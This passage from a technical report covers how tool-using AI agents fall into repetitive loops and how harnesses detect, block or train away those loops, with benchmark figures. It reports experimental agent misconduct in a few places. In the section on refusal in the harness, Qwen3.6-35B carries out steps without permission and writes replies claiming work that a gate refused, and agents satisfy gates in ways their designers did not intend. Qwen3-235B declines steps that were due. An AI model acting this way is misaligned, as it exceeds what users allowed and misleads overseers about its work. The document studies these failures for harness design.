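A graded response avoids having to choose a single threshold. *Doom Loop Detection* describes one in the agent-building kit from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. By default, the kit treats two calls as the same if all their inputs match. With the recommended settings, it records the second identical call, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth. Developers can change which inputs it compares, choose a milder response for a tool that repeats harmlessly, and have a stronger model take over for one turn when the kit detects repetition.

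| Detector | Main thresholds | Effect on the six-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4 identical steps, 3 identical errors, 3 messages, or 6 cycles of alternation | None |
| Vstorm | 3 identical calls in a row, or A-B-A-B | None |
| zeptoclaw | 3 identical actions among the last 8, or 3 unchanged screens | None |
| OpenRouter | Note at 2 identical calls, block at 3, stop at 6 | Notes steps 2, 4 and 6 if it compares only inputs |
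| *MTA-Agent* | 2 failed calls in a row | Stops after step 6 |

The appropriate threshold depends on what the harness does when it detects a loop. It should be higher for stopping the run than for logging a note, because a mistaken stop can waste an hour of good work and a mistaken note does almost no harm. Polling also needs its own treatment. *Loop Detection*, a copy of the documentation for the assistant OpenClaw, lists separate detectors for repeated calls, polling without any change, and alternation. An operator who gets false alarms can switch off the detector responsible and keep the others.

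The exact-repeat test flags the second identical call, which is earlier than most of these detectors. Four identical steps in a row already contain three exact repeats. The agent in the server example would not have triggered OpenHands' rule, because it ran the search only three times, with other work in between.

### Repeated calls after the history is shortened

An agent might repeat a call because it no longer has a record of the first one. To test this, Chen and colleagues used CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming puzzles into tasks an agent solves through a series of tool calls. When the history grew beyond 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the same model.

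Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of 300 tasks with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. The rate rose to 64.7% when the harness summarised at 2,048 tokens. Larger and newer models were affected too. On the tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs without summaries and 61.9% with them. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, at 44.0% without summaries and 43.7% with them. These summaries came far earlier than they would in most deployed agents, which have much larger context windows, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

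A more direct experiment used 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the model's next action. The researchers made two versions of each history, which differed only in whether they included the record of the latest completed call and its result. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This is good evidence that losing the record causes immediate repetition.

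The wording of the record made little difference. Another test sampled the model at 150 points where it had looped. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. A note that the model had proposed a call but not run it did not affect whether it then made that call.

The model also partly distinguished polling from looping. With the full record, it made the call again in 51.7% of samples at 80 points where an earlier call had returned a changed result, compared with 16.5% at points where it had looped.

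Listing past calls in the summary did not prevent most loops, even though a record is so effective at the next step. Chen and colleagues tried three summaries with an explicit record of past actions, and Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. The rate was highest with a ledger of actions already tried. Each figure comes from one run through the 300 tasks, so this ledger may not have made looping worse than the standard summary's 57.3%, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. With a fourth version, which had a ledger of instructions, the model looped in 50.0% of runs.

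Under standard summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The first figure is close to the 29.0% for the full history, so the increase in repetition came mainly from summarised calls. The model often repeated calls that were still in its context, so a record helps an agent only if the agent uses it. Selection records likewise do nothing to prevent loops if they are kept in a log for auditors and never reach the model.

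In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat a repeated step as a kind of hallucination when it conflicts with the history in the agent's context. They distinguish this from mistakes an agent makes because its context no longer contains the relevant history. Repeating a call that is still in the context is therefore a hallucination, but repeating a summarised call is one only if the summary still shows that the agent made it.

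*MIRAGE-Bench* includes test cases in which the history contains repetitive actions and the agent should try something else. The researchers freeze the context just before the decision, ask the model for its next action, and have a second model judge whether the action is faithful to that context. An operator could build similar tests from real traces by cutting each one off just before a known repeat.

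### Blocking repeated calls

A harness can also refuse to run a repeated call. The blocker that Chen and colleagues tested returned the earlier result with a warning instead. Its effect depends on what one counts:

| Measure, Qwen3-8B with summaries | Without blocker | With blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a loop among the calls that ran | 57.3% | 5.7% |
| Tasks in which the agent proposed a call it had already run | 69.8% | 71.3% |
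| Steps per task | 15.00 | 14.71 |
| Tokens per task | 23,900 | 24,900 |
| Tasks solved | 25.1% | 25.3% |

The blocker stopped most repeated calls from running, but the agent proposed them as often as before. It still had to generate each refused call, so the blocker saved no tokens. Chen and colleagues also report a loop rate of 46.7% with the blocker. They do not explain exactly why this is lower than the 71.3%, since both figures include refused calls. The share of tasks with repeated proposals is the clearest measure of the agent's own behaviour, because it was recorded the same way with and without the blocker.

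A blocker is still worthwhile when a repeated call would do harm, such as sending a payment twice, but it needs exceptions for tools whose results change over time. A blocker that refused every repeated call would have returned the old result, "running", at step 4 of the example trace, and the agent would never have learned that the job was done. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 10.7% of actions were repeated calls that returned something new.

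### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' main proposal, also called DeLoop, trains the model on pairs of actions from the agent's own runs instead of changing the harness. When the exact-repeat test finds a repeat, the repeated call becomes the rejected action. The preferred action is the first later one in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server example, the model learns to prefer `MarkVisited` to another search. No one has to label the pairs or know whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

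The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from such pairs. It minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here x is the history before the repeat, y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the rejected one. The functions π and π₀ give the probability of an action under the model in training and the original model, respectively. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

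When Qwen3-8B was given summaries, training cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. Steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67 and tokens by 47%, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same, at 25.9%. Training needed both the preferred and the rejected action in each pair, since training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%. In a separate test, training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs did not lower the loop rate.

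A shorter run has fewer opportunities to loop, so part of the reduction could come from stopping earlier. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing steps six to ten of each run, where the share of steps that were repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. The trained model therefore also repeated itself less while it was still working.

The trained model often stopped sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, training raised the share of next actions that submitted an answer from 3.6% to 24.0%. The share that matched the action that had originally broken the loop stayed at about 20%. Training therefore taught the model to avoid the repeat more than it taught a particular action to take instead. The earlier answers were no less accurate. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1% of runs, but the untrained model took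 13.0 steps.

Training also removed some useful repeats. Repeated calls that returned a new result fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps and, because runs were also shorter, from about 1.6 to 0.3 per task. Operators whose agents have to wait for slow jobs should check that the agents still poll those jobs after such training.

Larger models gained more. With summaries, Qwen3-14B's loop rate fell from 42.9% to 12.3% and its success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%. For Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These gains made up for most of the drop in success rate that summarising had caused in the two models.

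Results on other tasks were mixed. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on additional kinds of task looped in 1.2% of runs on BrowseComp-Plus, down from 22.4%, and its accuracy did not change. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Loops and failure

Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with summaries, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 47.6% and 11.7%. In *OpenResearcher*, failed runs averaged 48.8 searches and successful runs averaged 22.1.

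These are correlations, and a hard task can cause both loops and failure, because the agent works on it for longer and has more chances to repeat itself. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 repeats on average but were 10.5 steps longer than its other runs, so repeats alone do not account for the extra steps.

Chen and colleagues also found that, with the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact repeat as in tasks without one. For tasks in which the agent repeated a call and got a new result, the ratio was 2.00. Those calls returned new information, so waste is unlikely to explain their association with failure. A more plausible explanation is that difficult tasks need more checks and also fail more often.

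Liu and Zhu reduced the problem by comparing different agents on the same question. Agents that repeated their queries more were slightly less likely to find a document containing the answer. The link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for general differences between the agents, so weaker agents may just repeat themselves more. When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu suggest that failure leads to long searches at least as much as long searches lead to failure.

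Experiments that reduce loops are more informative. The blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running, and training greatly reduced the number that Qwen3-8B proposed, but neither changed the model's success rate much. For that model, loops seem to have wasted steps without causing many failures. The gains of about seven points in the two larger models suggest that loops can also cause failures, although training may have improved those models' choices in other ways.

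In a simulated version of the puzzle, Zenkri and Brock sometimes told GPT-4o, an older model, the opposite of what its move had done. When 40% of the reports were false, loops were about 26% less common than with accurate reports, and the success rate was 2.85 times the original 23.3%. The false reports may have pushed the model out of its loops, but they also changed the information behind every other decision, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of looping.

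A loop is a useful warning, but a loop alone is a poor reason to end a run. More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs still succeeded, and a harness that stopped these runs at the first repeat would have lost many of those successes.

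## Designing rules that make an agent act after it searches

A designer can restrict what an agent may do right after a tool search, instead of waiting for a loop to appear in the trace. Most such rules bar the agent from searching again until it has used a tool it found. They range from a sentence in the prompt to a program that lists every permitted step. The stricter ones prevent some fruitless searches, but they can leave an agent without the tool it needs.

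### From advice to a state machine

The loosest rule is advice in the agent's prompt. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) presents BRIA, an agent for large tool catalogues. BRIA is prompted to use a tool already on display before retrieving more. An agent with such a prompt can still search again when the results are plainly useless, but it can also ignore the advice.

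The harness can cap consecutive searches by counting the tool searches since the last execution and refusing another once the count reaches a limit, such as three. Strict alternation sets this limit to one.

Some designs go further and divide the work into one phase for finding tools and another for using them. *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song et al., 2024) describes such a pipeline. The agent splits the request into subtasks, retrieves several candidate tools for each, selects one and runs it. If the tool fails, the agent selects again from the same candidates, up to a fixed number of times, so it can't find a tool that the retrieval missed. OpenAI sets a similar order for agents that write programs to call tools. A running program can't start a tool search, so the model has to load the tools first.

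The rules for a phase can set minimums as well as maximums. *T-Search* (2026) describes an agent for information search that works in up to five rounds of about 32,000 tokens each. The harness locks the search function once a round has used 75% of its budget, but the agent must make at least five searches and save one passage before it can start another round. These rules can conflict. If four long results used up 75% of the budget, the agent could neither search again nor start another round, so a designer has to provide a way to continue. The harness also rejects a final answer while half or more of the question's parts are unresolved, except in the last round, when it lifts this restriction so that the agent can finish.

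A full state machine lists every state the agent can be in and every permitted move between them. In *SHERPA* (2025), moves can have conditions, and a language model can choose among the available moves. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent that runs engineering simulations generates an operation and then verifies it. If the check fails, the agent refines the operation and verifies it again. The agent can also ask the engineer for help. If the agent itself fails in any state, the run pauses and can resume later.

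*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) criticizes existing systems for fixing their states before the run begins, so the agent can't add one when it meets something unexpected. *SHERPA* seems to be a partial exception, because it stores the state machine as data that can change. For most tool catalogues, though, four kinds of action are enough to express the rule.

### Strict alternation as a transition table

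The table shows what an agent may do next under strict alternation. "Ask" sends the user a question, and "finish" ends the run, with or without an answer.

| Previous action | Search | Execute | Ask | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Execute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ask, after the reply | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

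The rule forbids only one of the sixteen combinations. It does not require a search between executions, so the agent can run ten tools in a row. Asking counts as a way of ending because it hands control to the user, whose reply starts a new turn.

The harness can apply the table with a short function, which it calls for every action the model requests:

```python
def handle(action, state, log):
    refused = (state.previous, action.kind) == ("search", "search")
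    log.append({
        "call": action.id,
        "from": state.previous,
        "to": action.kind,
        "decision": "refused" if refused else "allowed",
        "rule": "alternation-v1",
    })
    if refused:
        return error(action.id, "Run a tool, ask or finish before searching again.")
    result = run(action)
    if result.ran:
        state.previous = action.kind
    return result
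```

The function logs each transition before it runs the action, so the entry survives a crash. A refusal leaves the state unchanged, so the function also refuses a second attempt to search. Without the check on `result.ran`, a malformed call that never reached a tool would count as an execution and let the agent search again.

The error message also keeps the conversation valid, because each tool call in the history needs a matching result. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) describes a harness that returns such a message for every refused call. After repeated automatic refusals, the harness can ask a person to decide instead. This is sensible, since the blocker that Chen and colleagues tested did not reduce how often the agent proposed repeated calls.

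Some models can request several calls at once, which complicates the rule. If one response contains two searches, the function rejects the second. If it contains a search followed by an execution, the function allows both, although the model chose the execution before it had the search results. OpenAI lets developers set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits each response to at most one call.

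### The repeating pair

Strict alternation caps consecutive searches at one, and the execution that follows can bring in facts that another search would not. An agent that opens a customer's record may learn that the invoices are in a different system, which gives it a better query. But the execution can also bring in nothing, as in this invented trace:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_tools("customer invoices")` | `billing.list_invoices` |
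| 2 | `billing.list_invoices(customer=4417)` | "Error: no access" |
| 3 | `search_tools("customer invoices")` | `billing.list_invoices` |
| 4 | `billing.list_invoices(customer=4417)` | "Error: no access" |

The agent can repeat this pair forever without breaking the rule. Some loop detectors would also miss the repetition, because they look for identical calls in a row and neighbouring calls in this trace always differ. *G-ReAct* (2026), for example, describes a web-research agent that nudges its model towards new searches after two identical consecutive calls.

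The rule therefore needs a condition that something has changed since the last search. The harness can keep a count of searches and allow another one only while

searches since the last change < limit

The harness resets the count to zero when an execution adds a new call and result to the run, or when the user replies. With a limit of one, it would allow step 3, because the error in step 2 was new and might justify looking for another tool. It would refuse a search at step 5, because step 4 added nothing new. This condition also replaces the transition rule, because nothing has changed right after a search. The harness restricts only searches, so it does not affect polling.

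A new result isn't always useful. Timestamps can defeat this condition, as they do the exact-repeat test. The agent could also try one customer number after another and be allowed another search after each new error message.

Requiring every search to return at least one tool that the agent hasn't seen guarantees that the searches eventually stop. With the 412-tool catalogue from the sample selection record, an agent can make at most 412 searches. That limit is far too high to be useful on its own, so the harness still needs a cap on the whole run.

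### When the first search misses

Strict alternation can also fail when an agent is not looping at all. Suppose a search returns the right tool 60% of the time, the top-5 accuracy that Gaurav and colleagues reached in *Dynamic ReAct*. After the other 40% of first searches, the agent has only wrong tools to call, unless it asks the user or gives up. If each attempt were independent, the chance that n searches would all miss the tool would be:

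(1 − 0.6)ⁿ = 0.4ⁿ

One refined search would cut the failures to 16%, and two would cut them to 6.4%. The difference grows when a task needs several tools. With one search for each of three tools, the agent would find all three in 0.6³ = 21.6% of tasks, compared with 0.84³ ≈ 59.3% with one refinement per tool.

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a tool with a misleading description may stay hidden whatever the query, and sometimes the catalogue has no suitable tool. Suppose no query works for 20% of needs, and each search succeeds 75% of the time for the rest. The first search still finds the right tool in 60% of cases, but one refinement now leaves 25% of needs unmet and a second leaves 21.25%. The first refinement meets another 15% of needs and the second less than 4%, which is a reason to allow one refinement but not an unlimited number.

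A wrong call does little harm if the tool only reads data. The agent wastes some tokens and may learn something. But if the tool sends an email, deletes a record or makes a payment, the agent may not be able to undo the mistake. Suppose a user wants to cancel one invoice, and the search returns `billing.list_invoices` and `billing.delete_customer`. Neither tool cancels an invoice, but a rule that pushes the agent to execute something makes it more likely to call the second. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, the model that set the volume instead of playing a song made this kind of mistake.

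### Alternatives to a forced call

The agent can send several queries in one search. *AgenticRAG* (2026) does this for company documents, with up to five wordings of a query in one call and up to ten results for each. For tools, two queries in one call would give the same 16% failure rate as a refinement under the independence assumption, without an extra model call. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because the model writes both queries before it has any results. Sending several queries also uses more of the context. Five queries with five results each could load 25 definitions, or about 24,000 tokens at the average size in Anthropic's example. An explicit load step avoids most of this token use.

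If the harness allows one refinement, it should ensure that the second search can return different tools. When BRIA repeats a query, its controller leaves out the tools the agent already has and returns the next-best ones. Mazhar and colleagues report that one model solved 17 of 75 tasks on a planning benchmark with this feature and 12 without it. BRIA's agent also describes a missing capability by its goal, available inputs, required output and subject area, so a refined query can change one of these and keep the rest.

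Read-only trials let the agent test a tool before committing to it. BRIA can investigate several candidates in separate branches, each with its own history. The agent then compares the results and keeps only the useful ones, so failed attempts don't fill its context. Mazhar and colleagues restrict the branches to tools that don't change anything. A harness that strictly alternates search and execution could similarly let the agent try read-only tools freely after a search but require a person's approval for any tool that changes data. For this to work, the catalogue must correctly label which tools are read-only.

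The last remedy is to give the agent a way to report that its search found no suitable tool. The harness can offer a function such as `no_suitable_tool`, with fields for what the agent needed and a short explanation. An operator can then distinguish these cases from completed tasks and see which needs the catalogue does not cover. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to ask for an explanation or evidence in such a field, because asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead Claude to refuse.

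### Moatless-tools and SWE-Search

Rigid transitions can keep an agent from searching again as soon as it needs to. Moatless-tools, an early coding agent, had to move through fixed sequences, such as from planning to editing. If it discovered while planning that it needed to look at another file, it could not go straight back to searching the code. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) changed this so that planning could lead to any other state.

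The evaluation used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real software projects. With GPT-4o, the original version of the agent solved 24.3% and the relaxed version 25.7%, a difference of about four problems. The relaxed version could also write and run tests at any time, so the gain may not come from the freer transitions.

Antoniades and colleagues argue that strict transitions keep an agent on its goal, but an agent that can only edit may get stuck when it needs more information. They also argue that free transitions let an agent correct its course, but it may then loop with nothing to stop it. They think the small improvement reflects this trade-off.

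They then added a tree search, which tries several actions from the same point, scores the outcomes with a language model and can return to an earlier state. It also abandons a path after several low scores in a row. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 31.0%, and the average relative gain across five models was 23%. The freer agent did better with a mechanism that judged its progress, but this mechanism also gave it many more attempts at each problem. The results come from 2024 models that searched code, not a tool catalogue. They are a reason to doubt that a fixed order is best, but they don't measure strict alternation.

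### Enforcement by prompt

A designer can write a rule into the prompt, force the model's choice through the API, hide tools, or refuse calls in the harness. The prompt is the easiest of these to change, but agents don't follow it reliably. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) puts its checks in software around the agent because prompts can't reliably control models with different training. An agent's own judgement may not stop it from searching either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that most agents kept searching after judging five results in a row useless.

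More structured prompts work somewhat better. In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) had a model answer fixed questions about its instructions before acting. The model succeeded in 90.2% of tests across 87 scenarios, compared with 86.1% with free-form reasoning and 81.5% without reasoning. The tests came from the developers' own framework for customer-service agents.

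Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared advice and enforcement directly. They gave agents a ten-step project plan. Over 44 turns, scripted messages asked for steps out of order, changed the plan and sometimes mentioned finished steps without asking for them again. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out each requested step once when it was due, repeated a step only on request and did nothing else. Each figure below comes from 128 runs:

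| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan and conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| The same, with an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| The same, with an instruction at each turn instead of the checklist | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same instruction, with a gate that refused violations | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The gate made the result almost independent of the model. With the other methods, the smaller model did worse than the larger one. Reasoning helped the larger model a lot when it had only the plan or the checklist, but added only four points when it got the instruction at each turn. Part of the gate's advantage came from strict scoring, which counted a step as done if the agent cited its code while declining to do it. Without that penalty, the difference between the instruction and the gate was no longer statistically significant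 for Qwen3-235B. The rules concerned project steps rather than tool searches, so the percentages don't predict how well an alternation rule would work.

### Forced choices and hidden tools

API settings can restrict the model before it writes a call. The main options in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation and in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* are similar:

| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
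|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` | `Auto` |
| It must call some tool | `any` | `required` | `Any` |
| It must call one named tool | `tool` | Forced function | `Any` with one allowed name |
| It can't call a tool | `none` | `none` | `None` |
| It can call only some of the listed tools | No such setting | `allowed_tools` | `allowed_function_names` |

Forcing a tool call after each search would enforce the execution half of strict alternation, but the model could no longer use plain text to ask a question or finish. The harness would therefore have to offer `ask`, `finish` and `no_suitable_tool` as tools.

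Many current models don't support forced tool calls. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several others return an error if the tool-choice setting is `any` or `tool`. For these models, Anthropic recommends leaving the setting on `auto` and influencing the choice through the prompt, so the designer can only advise the model to act. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept forced calls, but they then skip their thinking and begin the response with the call. They can't state a reason before choosing, so the selection record loses one of its more useful fields.

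If the harness hides the search tool after each search, the model can still execute, ask or finish. How the harness hides the tool determines how much of the prompt cache is lost. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, any change to the tool definitions invalidates the whole cache, whereas a change to the tool-choice setting invalidates only the cached messages. With 55,000 tokens of definitions and 20,000 tokens of messages, removing one tool would invalidate all 75,000 tokens, and changing the setting would invalidate 20,000. Strict alternation could require one of these changes after every search and again after the next execution. Definitions that Claude loads through tool search don't invalidate the cache.

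OpenAI's `allowed_tools` restricts which tools are available without changing the tool list, which preserves the savings from caching. When an agent uses tool search, the restriction applies to the tools callable at that point. A harness can therefore limit the next call to the tools the agent has just loaded.

If software hides tools based on a model's judgement, a mistake can hide the one the agent needs. In the framework used by Karov and colleagues, each tool is available only while a related guideline is active. A model scores how well each guideline fits the conversation from 1 to 10, and the software activates those that score at least 6. Hiding tools also removes evidence from the log, which can show that the search tool was unavailable but not whether the agent would have chosen it.

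### Refusal in the harness

A harness that blocks calls keeps this evidence without changing the tool definitions. Anthropic documents this approach for Claude Code, its coding agent. A rule against certain shell commands, such as those beginning with `rm`, takes effect only when Claude attempts the command, so the cached prompt remains valid. Each blocked attempt still uses a model call.

A harness can refuse only the searches that pass through it. In the hosted tool search that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, the provider runs the search before the harness receives the response. To enforce strict alternation by refusing searches, a designer therefore has to use OpenAI's client-executed form or give Claude a custom search tool.

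The harness should also report a refusal in the same turn. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the harness at first reported refusals to Qwen3.6-35B only on the next turn, and 70 of 86 replies containing a refused action read as if the agent had completed the work. When the harness reported refusals in the same turn, none of 89 such replies did.

A gate becomes less reliable when the information it uses contains errors. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of about 0.8 errors per run into the gate's record of the project, success fell from 98% to 72%. In another test, they reworded the user's requests, and the model that matched requests to steps chose the correct step on just under 98% of turns instead of 100%. That is about one mistake per 44-turn run, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%.

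A rule about consecutive searches is less vulnerable to such errors, because the harness can check whether the last action was a search. It can also compare results without interpreting them. A rule that allowed another search only if none of the candidates suited the task would require a judgement about meaning, and the gate would enforce that judgement even when it was wrong. A gate of this kind lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55% on a benchmark where agents had to recognise from free text when an action was due.

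Agents can also satisfy a gate in ways the designer did not intend. In a version of the experiment with real tools, users sometimes asked for a step that depended on others that had not been done. Qwen3.6-35B carried out the missing steps without permission and then did the one the user wanted. The gate allowed every call because each was valid at the time. Adding a second gate, which checked each call against the user's request, raised success from 88% to 96%. Under strict alternation, an agent could similarly run an irrelevant tool just to be allowed to search again.

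A gate of this kind can't make an agent act. In the experiment without real tools, most errors that remained with the gate were omitted steps. In 17 of 68 such omissions, Qwen3-235B declined to take a step that was due. An agent that can't search again may likewise finish without trying any of the tools it found. The transition log records this as a refused search followed by "finish", so a reviewer can count these cases separately from completed tasks.

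## What experiments show about alternating search and execution

A limited search of the research literature found no experiment that changes only the alternation rule. Such an experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks, once with the harness refusing consecutive tool searches and once with it allowing them. The closest studies compare agents that differ in several ways. They provide fairly good evidence that an agent benefits from being able to search again after a tool returns something new. They don't show that forbidding two searches in a row helps, and the indirect evidence tends to count against a strict ban.

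### BRIA and its test tasks

BRIA comes closest to following an alternation rule. Mazhar and colleagues instruct it to call a displayed tool at once if the tool can supply missing information, even if only an intermediate value. If no displayed tool can, BRIA may search, but it must explain why those tools don't suffice and name a single next step. The harness checks only that this explanation isn't empty, so BRIA can still search twice in a row.

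For their October 2026 tests, Mazhar and colleagues combined the tools of two benchmarks into a catalogue of 1,897. Of these, 1,665 came from *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a retail benchmark for agents that have to discover their tools as they work. Each of its 327 tasks requires at least five different tool calls. Its tools include 185 that work and 925 unreliable variants, such as one that returns outdated values, with the defect stated in the description. The other 232 tools came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark built on 36 real MCP servers. Its tasks typically need three to six calls and don't name the tools. Mazhar and colleagues used only its read-only tools.

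The experiments tested three models on 75 tasks sampled from PlanBench-XL and 75 from MCP-Atlas. Every search returned 50 tools, and BRIA could search up to 20 times per task. On PlanBench-XL, a run succeeded only if the answer was correct and the agent had called every tool on at least one valid route. On MCP-Atlas, a model graded each answer by how many of the required facts it contained.

### From a shipment number to a refund time

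One PlanBench-XL task shows why a single search at the start is often not enough. A user gives a shipment number and a customer's name, and asks when the refund went through. The agent needs five tools in sequence:

1. From the shipment number to the order
2. From the order to the return request
3. From the return request to the internal review
4. From the internal review to the refund transaction
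5. From the refund transaction to the refund time

The later tools have less in common with the wording of the request, so a search based on that wording tends to miss them. BRIA searched again after each result. Once it had the identifier of the internal review, it could search for a tool that turns it into a refund transaction. It could hardly have written that query at the start without information about how the company organises its records. On PlanBench-XL, retrieving 50 tools once at the start never produced a complete route.

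An agent can also discover what it needs next by reading tool descriptions instead of running tools. For example, it could search for a tool that returns refund times, read that the tool requires a transaction number, and then search for a tool that returns that number. Working backwards like this takes several searches in a row, which strict alternation forbids. Across the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, those that searched more often by desired output also solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.80. Stronger models may do both, so the correlation doesn't show that backward searches caused the success.

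### BRIA against other agents

Mazhar and colleagues compared BRIA with three other agents that can search during a task. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, 2025) proposes an agent that requests tools whenever it detects a missing capability. In *FitText* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model describes the tool it needs and refines that description using the search results. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that keeps a typed record of trusted facts and checks formal conditions before and after each call. The table also includes agents that received their tools once, at the start. All scores are percentages.

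| Method | PlanBench-XL, GPT-6 Luna | PlanBench-XL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | PlanBench-XL, GLM-5.3 Flash | MCP-Atlas, GPT-6 Luna | MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3.8 Flash | MCP-Atlas, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed tools | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| 50 tools, retrieved once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.6 | 64.1 |
| 250 tools, retrieved once | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
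| 500 tools, retrieved once | 18.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MCP-Zero | 18.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| FitText | 2.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 24.7 | 70.6 | 64.9 |
| ToolGate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| BRIA | 22.7 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 81.5 |

Among the agents that had to find their own tools, BRIA had the best or joint-best score in every column, but its lead over MCP-Zero was often small. On PlanBench-XL with GPT-6 Luna, BRIA led by 17 tasks to 14 (22.67% to 18.67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It led by 29 tasks to 24 with GLM-5.3 Flash, and the two tied at 28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On MCP-Atlas, most of BRIA's advantage came from the runs with Gemini. If a score of at least 0.75 counts as a solved task, BRIA solved 70 tasks with Gemini and MCP-Zero solved 58, while BRIA led by one task with each of the other models.

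The difference in input tokens was larger. On PlanBench-XL, BRIA used less than half as many as MCP-Zero. The instruction to use displayed tools first may have contributed, because avoiding a search keeps up to 50 tool definitions out of the context. But BRIA's branches also keep failed attempts out of the context, and Mazhar and colleagues do not report how many searches each agent made.

One MCP-Atlas task shows that executing a tool after a search can also mislead an agent. A user wanted details of a video game purchase on a particular date. MCP-Zero queried a collection of purchase records, found a record without a game title, and gave up. BRIA examined two databases in separate branches and found the title in the shop's customer records.

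FitText exhausted its search budget in 52 to 68 of the 75 PlanBench-XL runs, depending on the model. Mazhar and colleagues conclude that it searches too much, but their set-up probably contributed to this result. Each request for a tool used four searches (three rounds of refinement and a final search), so if FitText had the same limit of 20 as BRIA, it could make only five requests per task. The researchers also re-implemented FitText from its paper and did not test its strongest version. The result shows that four searches per request are too many under a tight limit, but it does not show that a second search is wasteful.

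On PlanBench-XL, ToolGate tried tools after each search but still ran out of searches in 33 to 68 of the runs, and it solved none of the tasks. It tried the tools it found in ranked order and kept the first result that passed its checks. Several tools can accept and return the same types of data, so the wrong tool's result may pass.

### What BRIA's ablations isolate

BRIA differs from MCP-Zero in its instruction about displayed tools, and it also has isolated branches, structured queries and a search that leaves out tools the agent has already seen. Mazhar and colleagues tested BRIA without some of these other parts, but never without the instruction.

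Excluding tools already seen had the clearest effect on search. Without this exclusion, GPT-6 Luna solved 12 PlanBench-XL tasks, fewer than MCP-Zero's 14, so the exclusion alone could account for BRIA's lead with that model. The exclusion matters only when BRIA repeats a query, and strict alternation would refuse the repeated search if it came immediately after the first.

Another test skipped the step in which BRIA compares its branches and keeps only the useful ones, so every branch was added to the context. On PlanBench-XL, GPT-6 Luna solved one more task and the other models solved the same number as before. On MCP-Atlas, scores fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Input tokens rose in all six comparisons.

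A third test removed search. The agent received all the tools it needed plus three faulty versions of each, about 53 tools in total. GPT-6 Luna solved 48% of tasks as a standard agent and 88% with BRIA. The other two models, which already solved more than 90%, gained 2.7 and 5.3 percentage points with BRIA.

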